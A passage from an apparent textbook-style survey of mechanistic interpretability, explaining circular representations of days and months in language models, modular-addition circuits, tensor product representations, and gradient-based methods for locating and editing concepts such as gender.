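To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has the circles too. A model can therefore represent the days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

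The researchers then took the activation at the word "Monday" and moved it within the plane of the circle to the position for another day, such as Thursday. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could affect the answer. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. In layer 8 of Mistral, the circle from the SAE, which was found without labelled days, made the new answer score 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to labelled examples. When the researchers tried points all over the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

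If the angle encodes the day, a model could add days by adding angles. With Monday at 0°, Friday is four days later, at 4 × 360/7 = 205.7°. Adding three days adds 3 × 360/7 = 154.3°, which brings the total to 360°, or Monday again. The interventions show that the models use the circle to determine the day, but they don't show that the models add in this way.

### Addition modulo 113

A much smaller network does add angles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these first, and it took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all of the other pairs right.

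The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), its coordinates on a circle, where w = 2πk/113. The number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add a and b, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

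In the sum of Friday and three days, Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43) and the point for three days is at (−0.90, 0.43). The first identity gives 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 and the second gives 0.39 − 0.39 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the position of Monday.

The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

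Ablations support this account. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores use almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the activations along these directions, the network's loss, already tiny, fell by half. When they removed that part and kept the rest, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores hurt performance considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

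In this network, 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a single frequency, so each circle has its own group of neurons. But an individual neuron's activation rises and falls many times as the input number increases, and a position on the circle can be determined only from the group.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different procedure. They call the procedure described above the Clock. It has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, which attention makes possible. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but it used a procedure they call the Pizza.

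The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the line containing the midpoint gives the answer. The network can identify this line approximately with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

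The midpoint does not identify the sum when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar errors. Several circles with different frequencies help, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network was 32.8 per cent accurate with only one circle left in place and 91.4 per cent accurate with three.

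This weakness also makes it possible to tell which procedure a network uses. The Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The Clock formula has only the second factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

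Small changes in design can determine whether a network uses the Pizza or the Clock algorithm. As the researchers gradually strengthened the input-dependent part of the attention, networks switched abruptly from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher strength. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks had circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers on a line or a curve in three dimensions, and the researchers did not establish how those networks add.

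Finding a circle therefore does not show how the network uses it. Some later researchers argue, however, that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they look. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) treated all the neurons in one representation as a group and compared the resulting shapes across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with learned attention use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, despite their low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of recovering a number from its remainders.

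This dispute is partly about how much detail a description must include before two procedures count as different. Their formulas differ, since one makes systematic errors on opposite numbers that the other does not. At a more abstract level, periodic features seem to suit the task whatever the architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, and researchers have also taught the task to a method that is not a neural network.

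### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by adding numbers, rather than by turning its circle of months. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, much as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February.

They located the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout the model, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum. They also copied part of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, copying in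 this second direction gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never gave a month.

The model does use circles in the addition, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit of the sum, and the position on the circle with period 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86 per cent.

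Some of the 28 neurons seem to follow narrow numerical rules when one studies them individually, like the many neurons that Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found behind ordinary arithmetic in large language models. Neuron 8887, for example, multiplies two values. One is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is large when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Each neuron writes its own vector, and the vectors from neurons with the same period add up to one that points to the right place on their circle. In this case, at least, the narrow rules and the geometric algorithm could be two descriptions of one mechanism, even though they seem hard to reconcile.

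Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that add forwards. They did not work out how Llama turns a sum of 14 into February. That step seems to be harder than the addition, because Llama had often computed the correct sum on month questions it got wrong, such as 30 for twenty months after October. Their result is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the circle at the word for the day. The circle may represent the starting day or month, even if the model then adds by other means.

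### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found that Mistral places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the points between two days on the circle represented times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt this interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

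The researchers also asked the model to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by about a minute, while a change of the same size along a direction outside the plane shifted it by one to two hours. Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly moved activations from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between them.

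When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. The words for the seven days explain part of this stepwise pattern, but some of it remained when the researchers excluded those words from the output. Separate states are also unusually easy to find with weekdays, because there are only seven. A quantity with many more values, such as the number of characters in a line of text, might fill its curve more evenly. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a language model uses curved representations to count those characters.

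The circle shows which weekdays are neighbours, which a list of seven overlapping directions, one for each day, would leave out. Llama may not need this information, because it adds months and weekdays as ordinary numbers. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which circles arise from correlations in the training text, so the arrangement could be partly a by-product of how people write about days.

### Who chases whom

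"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. If a network represented a sentence by adding one vector for each word, it would give both sentences the same vector. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to distinguish them. Each word, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role, such as subject or object. The network multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector, then adds the results for all the pairs.

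Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3). Their plain sum is (3, 4) in either order. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), then, leaving out the verb,

cats chase dogs: (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 1, 3)

dogs chase cats: (1, 3, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2, 1) = (1, 3, 2, 1)

Here each role has its own pair of entries, but the scheme doesn't depend on that. With the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), "cats chase dogs" becomes (3, 4, 1, −2), and every entry combines both words. Adding the two halves and dividing by two gives (2, 1), which is "cats". Subtracting the second half from the first and dividing by two gives "dogs".

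Smolensky meant this as a design for networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper of which he is a co-author, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training. They fitted the equation

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to a network's own vectors. Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication described above, and W and b allow the result to be stretched, rotated and shifted. They then replaced the network's vector with E and let the rest of the network continue from there. Its behaviour changed little. They report such structure in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven large language models, and they studied one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

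With 50,000 words and ten roles, the product needs only 50,010 vectors. A separate direction for every pair, such as "cats as subject", might explain the same behaviour, but a network would need 500,000 of them. McCoy and colleagues also fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This would be surprising if each pair's direction were independent of the others.

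They also edited the structure for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is better evidence than a close fit because it shows that the roles affect the network's behavior. But the researchers chose which roles to include, so a good result does not show that the network uses the same ones.

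### If shapes and products were the basis

To monitor the day of the week, a researcher would compute two weighted sums and then an angle from them. A single direction gives only one coordinate of a day's position on the circle. Along the line from the centre to Monday, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday are at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday are at −0.90. The researcher might call this a "Monday" direction, and it would pass a reading test for Monday, but she could not use it to distinguish a text about Tuesday from one about Sunday.

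Removing that direction would not remove the concept, because the remaining coordinate has a different value for each of the seven days and later layers could still use it to tell them apart. Removing the whole plane would delete all seven days at once, along with anything else stored there.

If a model represents a word by its product with the role it fills, the word no longer has a single direction. "Cats" has one direction as a subject and another as an object, and a search based on sentences about cats chasing things might find only the subject direction. Removing "cats" from the model would require removing its product with every role it can fill.

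## Gender in BERT and Llama: gradients with respect to the weights

A network learns about days, plurals and gender through gradients, although it computes none while it is running. Some researchers have asked whether gradients also reveal where that knowledge is.

Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, which is how the model learns concepts. After training, researchers use gradients to score units such as neurons, as RelP does. A few researchers also treat a pattern of gradients as a unit in its own right. They look for a direction in the space of all the model's weights that recurs whenever an example involves gender, and propose it as the model's feature for gender. The usefulness of gradients for training and scoring does not show that this approach works.

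### What training leaves in the weights

In a linear layer, a gradient has a simple form, which Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, use to study how language models store new information. Suppose the layer turns activations x into outputs z = Wx. Let δ be the error signal, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each output. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies xⱼ and affects only zᵢ, so the loss changes with that weight at the rate δᵢxⱼ. Together, these rates form an outer product:

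gradient = δxᵀ

If the error signal is δ = (1, −1) and the incoming activations are x = (1, 2), the gradient has the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each row is x multiplied by one entry of δ. For a text of n tokens, the gradient is the sum of n such matrices, one per token, so n pairs of vectors describe it completely, even if the weight matrix has millions of entries.

Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient at each step. After T steps, the weights are

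W_T = W₀ − η(δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_Tx_Tᵀ)

The trained weights are the initial weights plus the sum of many products of errors and activations. This is only roughly true with Adam, which rescales the weight updates.

Suppose a layer has one output, two weights that start at (0, 0), and the input (1, 2). The target is 1 and the loss is ½(output − target)². The error is the output minus the target, or −1, and the gradient is the error times the input, or (−1, −2). One step of size 0.2 changes the weights to (0.2, 0.4), and the output becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The error and the gradient are now zero, so the gradient doesn't show the association between input and target that the weights have stored. If we change the target to 0, the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 2), which again lies along the direction of the input.

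But the gradient already lay along this direction before training, because in a single layer the direction comes from the input alone. Gradients in a deep network contain more information about what the network has learned, because the error signal for an early layer passes back through the weights of later layers.

Katz and colleagues use the term "imprint and shift" for how one gradient step changes an MLP. In their example, researchers train a model to answer "Paris" to the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". The update to the MLP's first matrix adds or subtracts copies of its input activations, which in their illustration correspond to the word "team". The update to the second matrix shifts the MLP's output towards the vector for "Paris".

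The error signal at the model's output is p − 1 for the target word, where p is the probability the model gave that word. For every other word, it is that word's probability. When the target is the right answer, the gradient is smaller the more probability the model already gives it. At a probability of 0.99, for example, the error on the target is only −0.01.

### One number for gender

In "Alice explained the vision as best … could", the missing word should be "she". Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, computed two gradients for each sentence of this kind, one with the pronoun that fits the name as the target and one with the other pronoun. They took the sentences from a collection of books, varied the names, and filtered out texts in which other words revealed the gender. For Alice, the difference between the gradients is

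d = g(she) − g(he)

The subtraction is meant to remove changes that have nothing to do with gender, such as those that make any pronoun more likely. The loss for a word is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the model computes probabilities by exponentiating its scores and dividing each result by the total. The total is the same for both pronouns, so it cancels, and d is the gradient of the score for "he" minus the score for "she". For example, if the model gives "she" a probability of 0.95 and "he" 0.03, the errors on "she" and "he" are −0.05 and 0.03 when "she" is the target, and 0.95 and −0.97 when "he" is the target. The differences are −1 and 1, as they would be for any other probabilities.

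GRADIEND, short for "gradient encoder decoder", compresses the gradient for the correct pronoun, g, into one number and tries to reconstruct d from it:

h = tanh(u · g + b)

d ≈ hv + c

Here u, v and c each have one entry for every weight the method covers, b is a single number, and tanh keeps h between −1 and 1. The method covers the word embeddings and all attention and MLP weights, but not the final layers that turn vectors into predictions. The encoder receives no labels marking which sentences are about women. But d points roughly one way when "she" is correct and the opposite way when "he" is, so the encoder can reduce its error by making h positive for one and negative for the other.

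Drechsel and Herbold tested seven models. Four (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and two sizes of BERT) fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides. The other three (GPT-2 and two 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2) use only the text before it. For race and religion, they hid words such as "African" or "Jewish" in sentences from Wikipedia and trained a separate encoder for each pair of groups. The table gives the correlation between h and its expected value, which is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The correlation in the last column also includes hidden words unrelated to the concept, for which h should be 0.

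| Pair | BERT base | Llama | Mean of seven models | Mean with neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female / male | 0.957 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.875 |
| Asian / Black | 0.996 | 0.901 | 0.959 | 0.865 |
| Asian / White | 0.963 | 0.884 | 0.942 | 0.816 |
| Black / White | 0.986 | 0.884 | 0.947 | 0.847 |
| Christian / Jewish | 0.986 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.894 |
| Christian / Muslim | 0.994 | 0.786 | 0.922 | 0.842 |
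| Jewish / Muslim | 0.995 | 0.821 | 0.948 | 0.893 |

The Llama models do worse on race and religion, probably because they split many racial and religious terms into several tokens, whereas "he" and "she" are single tokens.

### Gender, or the words "he" and "she"?

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The experimenter supplies the pronoun as the target, and Katz and colleagues show that the target word's vector dominates the error signal propagated back through the model. An encoder could therefore detect which pronoun the experimenter chose, even if the name "Alice" had no effect on the model. The neutral words don't rule this out, because their error signals contain other vectors.

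A better test uses words that were not in the encoder's training data. In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) trained an encoder on positive words, such as "great", and negative words, such as "bad", then tested it on held-out words. The encoder visibly separated the positive held-out words from the negative ones, though less clearly than it separated the training words. Because only a few words were held out, this is modest evidence that the encoder had learned something more general than a list of the training words.

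In BERT, the encoders for Black and White often behaved as if they distinguished White from non-White, although their training data included no Asian examples. In a multilingual version of BERT, the direction for "he" and "she" was sometimes associated with masculine and feminine articles in German. Drechsel and Herbold had no null controls for this comparison, so they treat such links as hypotheses.

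In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) ask a similar question about German grammar. "Der" is the article for a masculine subject, but also for feminine nouns in the dative and genitive. A model that follows the rules should treat these as different uses of the same word. Models often predicted German articles so confidently that the gradients for the correct article were close to zero, which made training unstable. The researchers therefore changed the method and gave the encoder the gradient for the wrong article, just as setting the target to 0 in the small example restored the direction (1, 2).

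They then used the decoder to edit the weights. In one German version of BERT, they trained an edit to replace "der" with "die" for feminine nouns in the genitive. The edit raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for those nouns. The probability also rose by 0.66 points for masculine nouns in the nominative, where there is no grammatical reason to expect a change, and by 0.18 points in neutral text. Edits for the same pair of articles also affected many of the same weights. Among the 1,000 weights that each edit affected most, the highest overlap between two such edits averaged 75 to 90 per cent across the models, depending on the articles. The figure was 39 per cent in a control group whose edits shared no pair of articles.

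Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations rather than abstract rules. The spillover supports this, although Llama, the largest of the six models, showed less of it. The overlap is weaker evidence because every edit from "der" to "die" starts from the same difference in the error signal, 1 for one article and −1 for the other. Some overlap would therefore be likely even in a model that used abstract rules to produce articles.

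### Editing the weights

Whatever the encoder detects, one can test whether the decoder's direction changes the model's behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold added a multiple of it to the original weights:

W′ = W + α(hv + c)

They tried 15 values of h and 16 of the step size α. In BERT, "he" became more probable and "she" less probable when h and α had the same sign, and the reverse happened when the signs differed. Large steps also damaged the model's predictions of unrelated words. For each model, the researchers looked for an edit that made the two pronouns about equally likely, kept both reasonably probable and left other predictions mostly intact.

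The gender edits had small side effects. On a test of general language ability, the average score of the seven models fell from 87.5 to 86.7. Their average stayed at 68.7 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and fell from 52.4 to 51.7 on SuperGLUE, a harder set. Two of the race edits lowered the general language score more, by 5.5 and 8.1 points. Drechsel and Herbold suspect that noisy training data caused these larger drops, since "white" and "black" are also colours and "Christian" is also a name.

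It is harder to tell whether the edits made the models less biased. The researchers ranked the edited models against other debiasing methods on two standard tests, with ranks scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For gender, the balanced edit scored 0.46, compared with 0.17 for the original models. Combined with INLP, an existing method that removes gender information from the model's activations, it scored 0.88, the best result. But edits that deliberately favoured one gender also ranked as less biased than the originals, scoring 0.36 and 0.32, so the tests can't be entirely accurate measures of bias. The shift in the pronouns' probabilities is more direct evidence that the direction passes the activation test.

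### Skills that nobody named in advance

GRADIEND needs a concept and a pair of words to start from. Other researchers have looked for structure in gradients without choosing a concept first.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that language models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. They reasoned that if a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, the gradients of its loss on the two should point in similar directions. They tested this on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters apart from its embeddings. They computed the gradient for each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability above about 0.9. They then scaled every gradient to length 1, which preserves even a tiny gradient's direction, and grouped the tokens by the angles between their gradients.

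Many of the 400 groups were coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually made for a consistent reason. Such groups would be likely in any case, because predictions of the same token have similar error signals. A group in which the model continued numbered sequences is better evidence of a shared skill, because the predicted numbers differed and the examples had only the skill in common.

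Michaud and colleagues also expected a few skills to be used very often and most of them rarely. On a logarithmic plot, the sizes of their groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strict test of it. The method assigns each token to one group, although most predictions probably draw on several skills. The researchers call it "neither very principled nor scalable".

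Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, allow several skills per prediction. They do for gradients roughly what a sparse autoencoder does for activations:

1. Run the model on one input and, as a reference, on another chosen at random.
2. Measure how far apart the two outputs are, and compute the gradient g of this distance with respect to the weights, holding the reference output fixed.
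3. Approximate g as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, g ≈ Σᵢ (rᵢ · g)vᵢ, keeping only the terms with the largest values of rᵢ · g.
4. Adjust the vectors rᵢ and vᵢ to reduce the error, and repeat with other inputs.

Each vᵢ is a direction in weight space, and Chrisman and colleagues call it a subnetwork. The gradient does not become zero when the model's answer is right, because the target is the model's output for another input.

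The researchers tested the method on small networks whose structure they knew. In a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, it found one direction for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 per cent. In a network that mixed ten inputs through five hidden neurons, it found one direction per input, although the directions shared weights. From these directions the researchers recovered the network's learned coefficients, with a squared correlation of 0.92. This is the best evidence that gradients can reveal what a network has stored, because the directions had to contain information about the learned weights as well as the inputs. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the corresponding output, even in a network trained to square its inputs, although very large moves began to affect other outputs.

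Results on a real language model are preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. One direction was most relevant where the model predicts "you" after "Thank", and another where it predicts "head" after "shook his". Most of the 100 seemed to have a recognisable meaning, but the reconstruction error was 40 per cent, so the directions left out much of what was in the gradients.

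The choice of reference output also matters. A uniform output would favour directions that push outputs towards unusually high or low values, and an average one might hide how outputs vary together. The researchers preferred a random example as the least biased option. All three choices seemed to give reasonable results in early trials, but the researchers did not compare them rigorously.

### How to change a concept, and where it is

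Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, summarise a reason to look for concepts in weight space, which is that gradient descent forms a network's mechanisms there. This is a good argument for studying the weights, but a weaker one for treating a gradient computed on a trained network as a mechanism that training produced. The gradient depends on a target that the experimenter chose, which may never have been used in training.

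A gradient with respect to the weights shows which small weight changes would most affect a chosen output, but the model may store the concept elsewhere. If a model looks up Alice's gender in an early layer and chooses the pronoun in a late one, changing the late layer can turn "she" into "he" while the early layer still represents Alice as a woman. Christensen and Smith cite earlier work which also found that researchers can edit a fact at a place where the model does not store it. Fitting GRADIEND to a network with random weights would help to distinguish weights that store gender from weights that only affect the pronoun, since a direction that separated "he" from "she" in that network could not come from learned gender.

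*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) provides further evidence that detecting a concept and changing it are different problems. It compares activations with gradients on 15 tasks and ten language models. For each, Drechsel and Herbold found directions using both GRADIEND, their own encoder-decoder method, and a plain average of the differences between examples. Overall, averaged activations were best for detecting a concept, and averaged gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour. The plain average was also better at detection than GRADIEND, which had no consistent advantage in changing behaviour. Most of the advantage of gradients remained when the researchers used gradients with respect to activations and left the weights unchanged, so a strong effect on behaviour does not show that the concept is naturally represented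 in weight space.

If a gradient direction were the basis of gender, the concept would be a tendency to change in a certain way, and it would always be relative to an alternative. The direction for "she" as opposed to "he" would differ from the direction for "she" as opposed to "they", and neither would be the direction for "she" alone. Monitoring would be awkward, because a researcher would have to choose a target word and run the model backwards as well as forwards for each reading, and the reading would depend partly on the word she chose. Editing would be easier, because she could change the weights once and use the altered model like any other. The edit would shift the balance between "he" and "she", but the model might still represent Alice's gender and use it elsewhere.

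## Eyeglasses in photographs: averaged gradients with respect to layer inputs

Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and differentiate a network's output with respect to the activations that enter a layer. The gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each activation.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) used such gradients to test whether an image classifier uses a given concept, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. They trained a linear classifier to tell a layer's activations on striped images from those on random ones. The direction v that separates the two sets is the concept activation vector. The dot product of v with the gradient of the zebra score is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move towards "striped". If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the rate is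 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving slightly towards "striped" would raise the score. The researchers computed the share of zebra photographs for which the rate was positive and compared it with the shares for vectors trained on random images.

Someone must choose stripes as a concept and collect striped images before running this test. Averaging gradients over many inputs can show what a network is sensitive to without requiring a list of concepts.

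### The average gradient outer product

For a function f and n inputs, the average gradient outer product is the matrix

A = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each entry of A is the average product of two partial derivatives, one for the input of its row and one for the input of its column. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² and the inputs (1, 5) and (−1, 3). The gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Both outer products have the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), so their average, A, does too. The zeros show that f doesn't depend on x₂. Averaging the gradients would have given (0, 0), because they cancel, and would have wrongly suggested that f doesn't depend on x₁ either.

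The matrix can also identify a combination of inputs. For f = x₁ + x₂, every entry of A is 1. Its leading eigenvector is (1, 1), the direction to which the output is most sensitive on average. A step along (1, −1) does not change f.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training builds this matrix into the weights. If W is a layer's weight matrix, then WᵀW describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input, because zᵀWᵀWz is the squared length of Wz. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) is that in a trained network

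WᵀW ∝ A^α

where A comes from gradients with respect to that layer's inputs. The 2022 paper had α = 1, and later versions allow other powers, such as 1/2. If the ansatz is right, each layer amplifies the patterns that most affect the output. One could then work out what a layer has learned from the output's sensitivities, without looking at the weights.

### Glasses, neckties and lipstick

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two small networks to detect eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They froze the first layer of one network at its random starting weights. Both networks fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer mistakes on new photographs. In its first layer, the diagonal of WᵀW has one entry for each pixel value, and the large entries form a picture of glasses.

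For four other attributes, the correlation between the first layer's WᵀW and A was 0.993 (five o'clock shadow), 0.970 (neckties), 0.998 (smiling) and 0.991 (rosy cheeks). On 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. Correlations were higher in narrower networks and in those whose weights started near zero, the conditions under which theorists expect layers to learn features.

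Some of this agreement is built in. The network's output is a function g of Wx, so by the chain rule its gradient is Wᵀ∇g, and therefore

A = WᵀKW

where K is the average outer product of the gradients ∇g. If the layer gives a pixel no weight, both WᵀW and A have zeros for that pixel, whatever the later layers do. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, compared WᵀW with a power of A in a network with five linear layers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 1.000 after training, but it had already been 0.915 before.

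Altering the photographs tests more directly which features a network uses. One network detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy, yet both matrices highlighted the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test photograph with the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 per cent, compared with 27.22 per cent when they replaced the eyes instead. The network had apparently learned something that tends to accompany lipstick, perhaps eye make-up.

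The researchers also kept only the 2 per cent of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries in the matrix and trained new networks on those. In many cases, the new networks were more accurate than the originals. The selected pixel values therefore contained enough information for the task, but the matrix entries correspond to positions in a photograph. This works for CelebA because the faces are aligned. Curves can appear anywhere in a picture, so a map of important pixels would not identify a curve detector.

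### Where the ansatz breaks down

The right power depends on the depth of the network. If three layers have one weight each, all equal to 2, the output is 8x, so the gradient is 8 and A is 64. The first layer's WᵀW is 4, which is the cube root of 64. Tansley and colleagues proved that in networks with L layers and no nonlinear functions, WᵀW equals A to the power 1/L. The proof assumes training in infinitely small steps from starting weights that are balanced between layers. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the balance develops during training. High correlations like those for the faces are weak evidence about which power is right, because if a single direction dominates A, all of its powers look similar.

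With ReLUs, there may be no power of A that satisfies the ansatz. Tansley and colleagues consider the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which two neurons can compute exactly, one for each input. W and WᵀW are then both the identity matrix. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, the gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0) equally often, and A has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so interpreting them as concepts would give a sum and a difference, even though the network handles its two inputs separately. Wider networks can compute the same function and satisfy the ansatz, so the example proves only that the ansatz doesn't always hold.

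Eigenvectors are also a poor way to list features in superposition, because they are perpendicular and there is only one for each dimension. Consider the triangle of three features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature on at a time. The outer products of the gradients, summed over the three outputs and averaged over the inputs, equal half the identity matrix. This means the outputs are, on average, equally sensitive to every direction in the plane, so the matrix can't be used to identify the directions of the three features.

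Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with a result that they derive from a condition on finished training, which is that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. Suppose that weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For a layer with inputs x and error signal δ, the condition is then that the average of δxᵀ, plus λW, equals zero. Multiplying by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

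WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (Wᵀδ)xᵀ

Here Wᵀδ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's inputs. The weights still reflect a sensitivity, but it is the sensitivity of the loss, multiplied by the inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues report that their theorem matches trained networks more closely than the ansatz does and explains why the ansatz usually holds. The condition may not hold in a network whose training stopped early.

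### Modular arithmetic without neurons

One can compute A for any differentiable function, including one that isn't a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used it to teach modular arithmetic to a kernel machine, which stores its training examples and compares each new input with all of them:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵀMxᵢ)²

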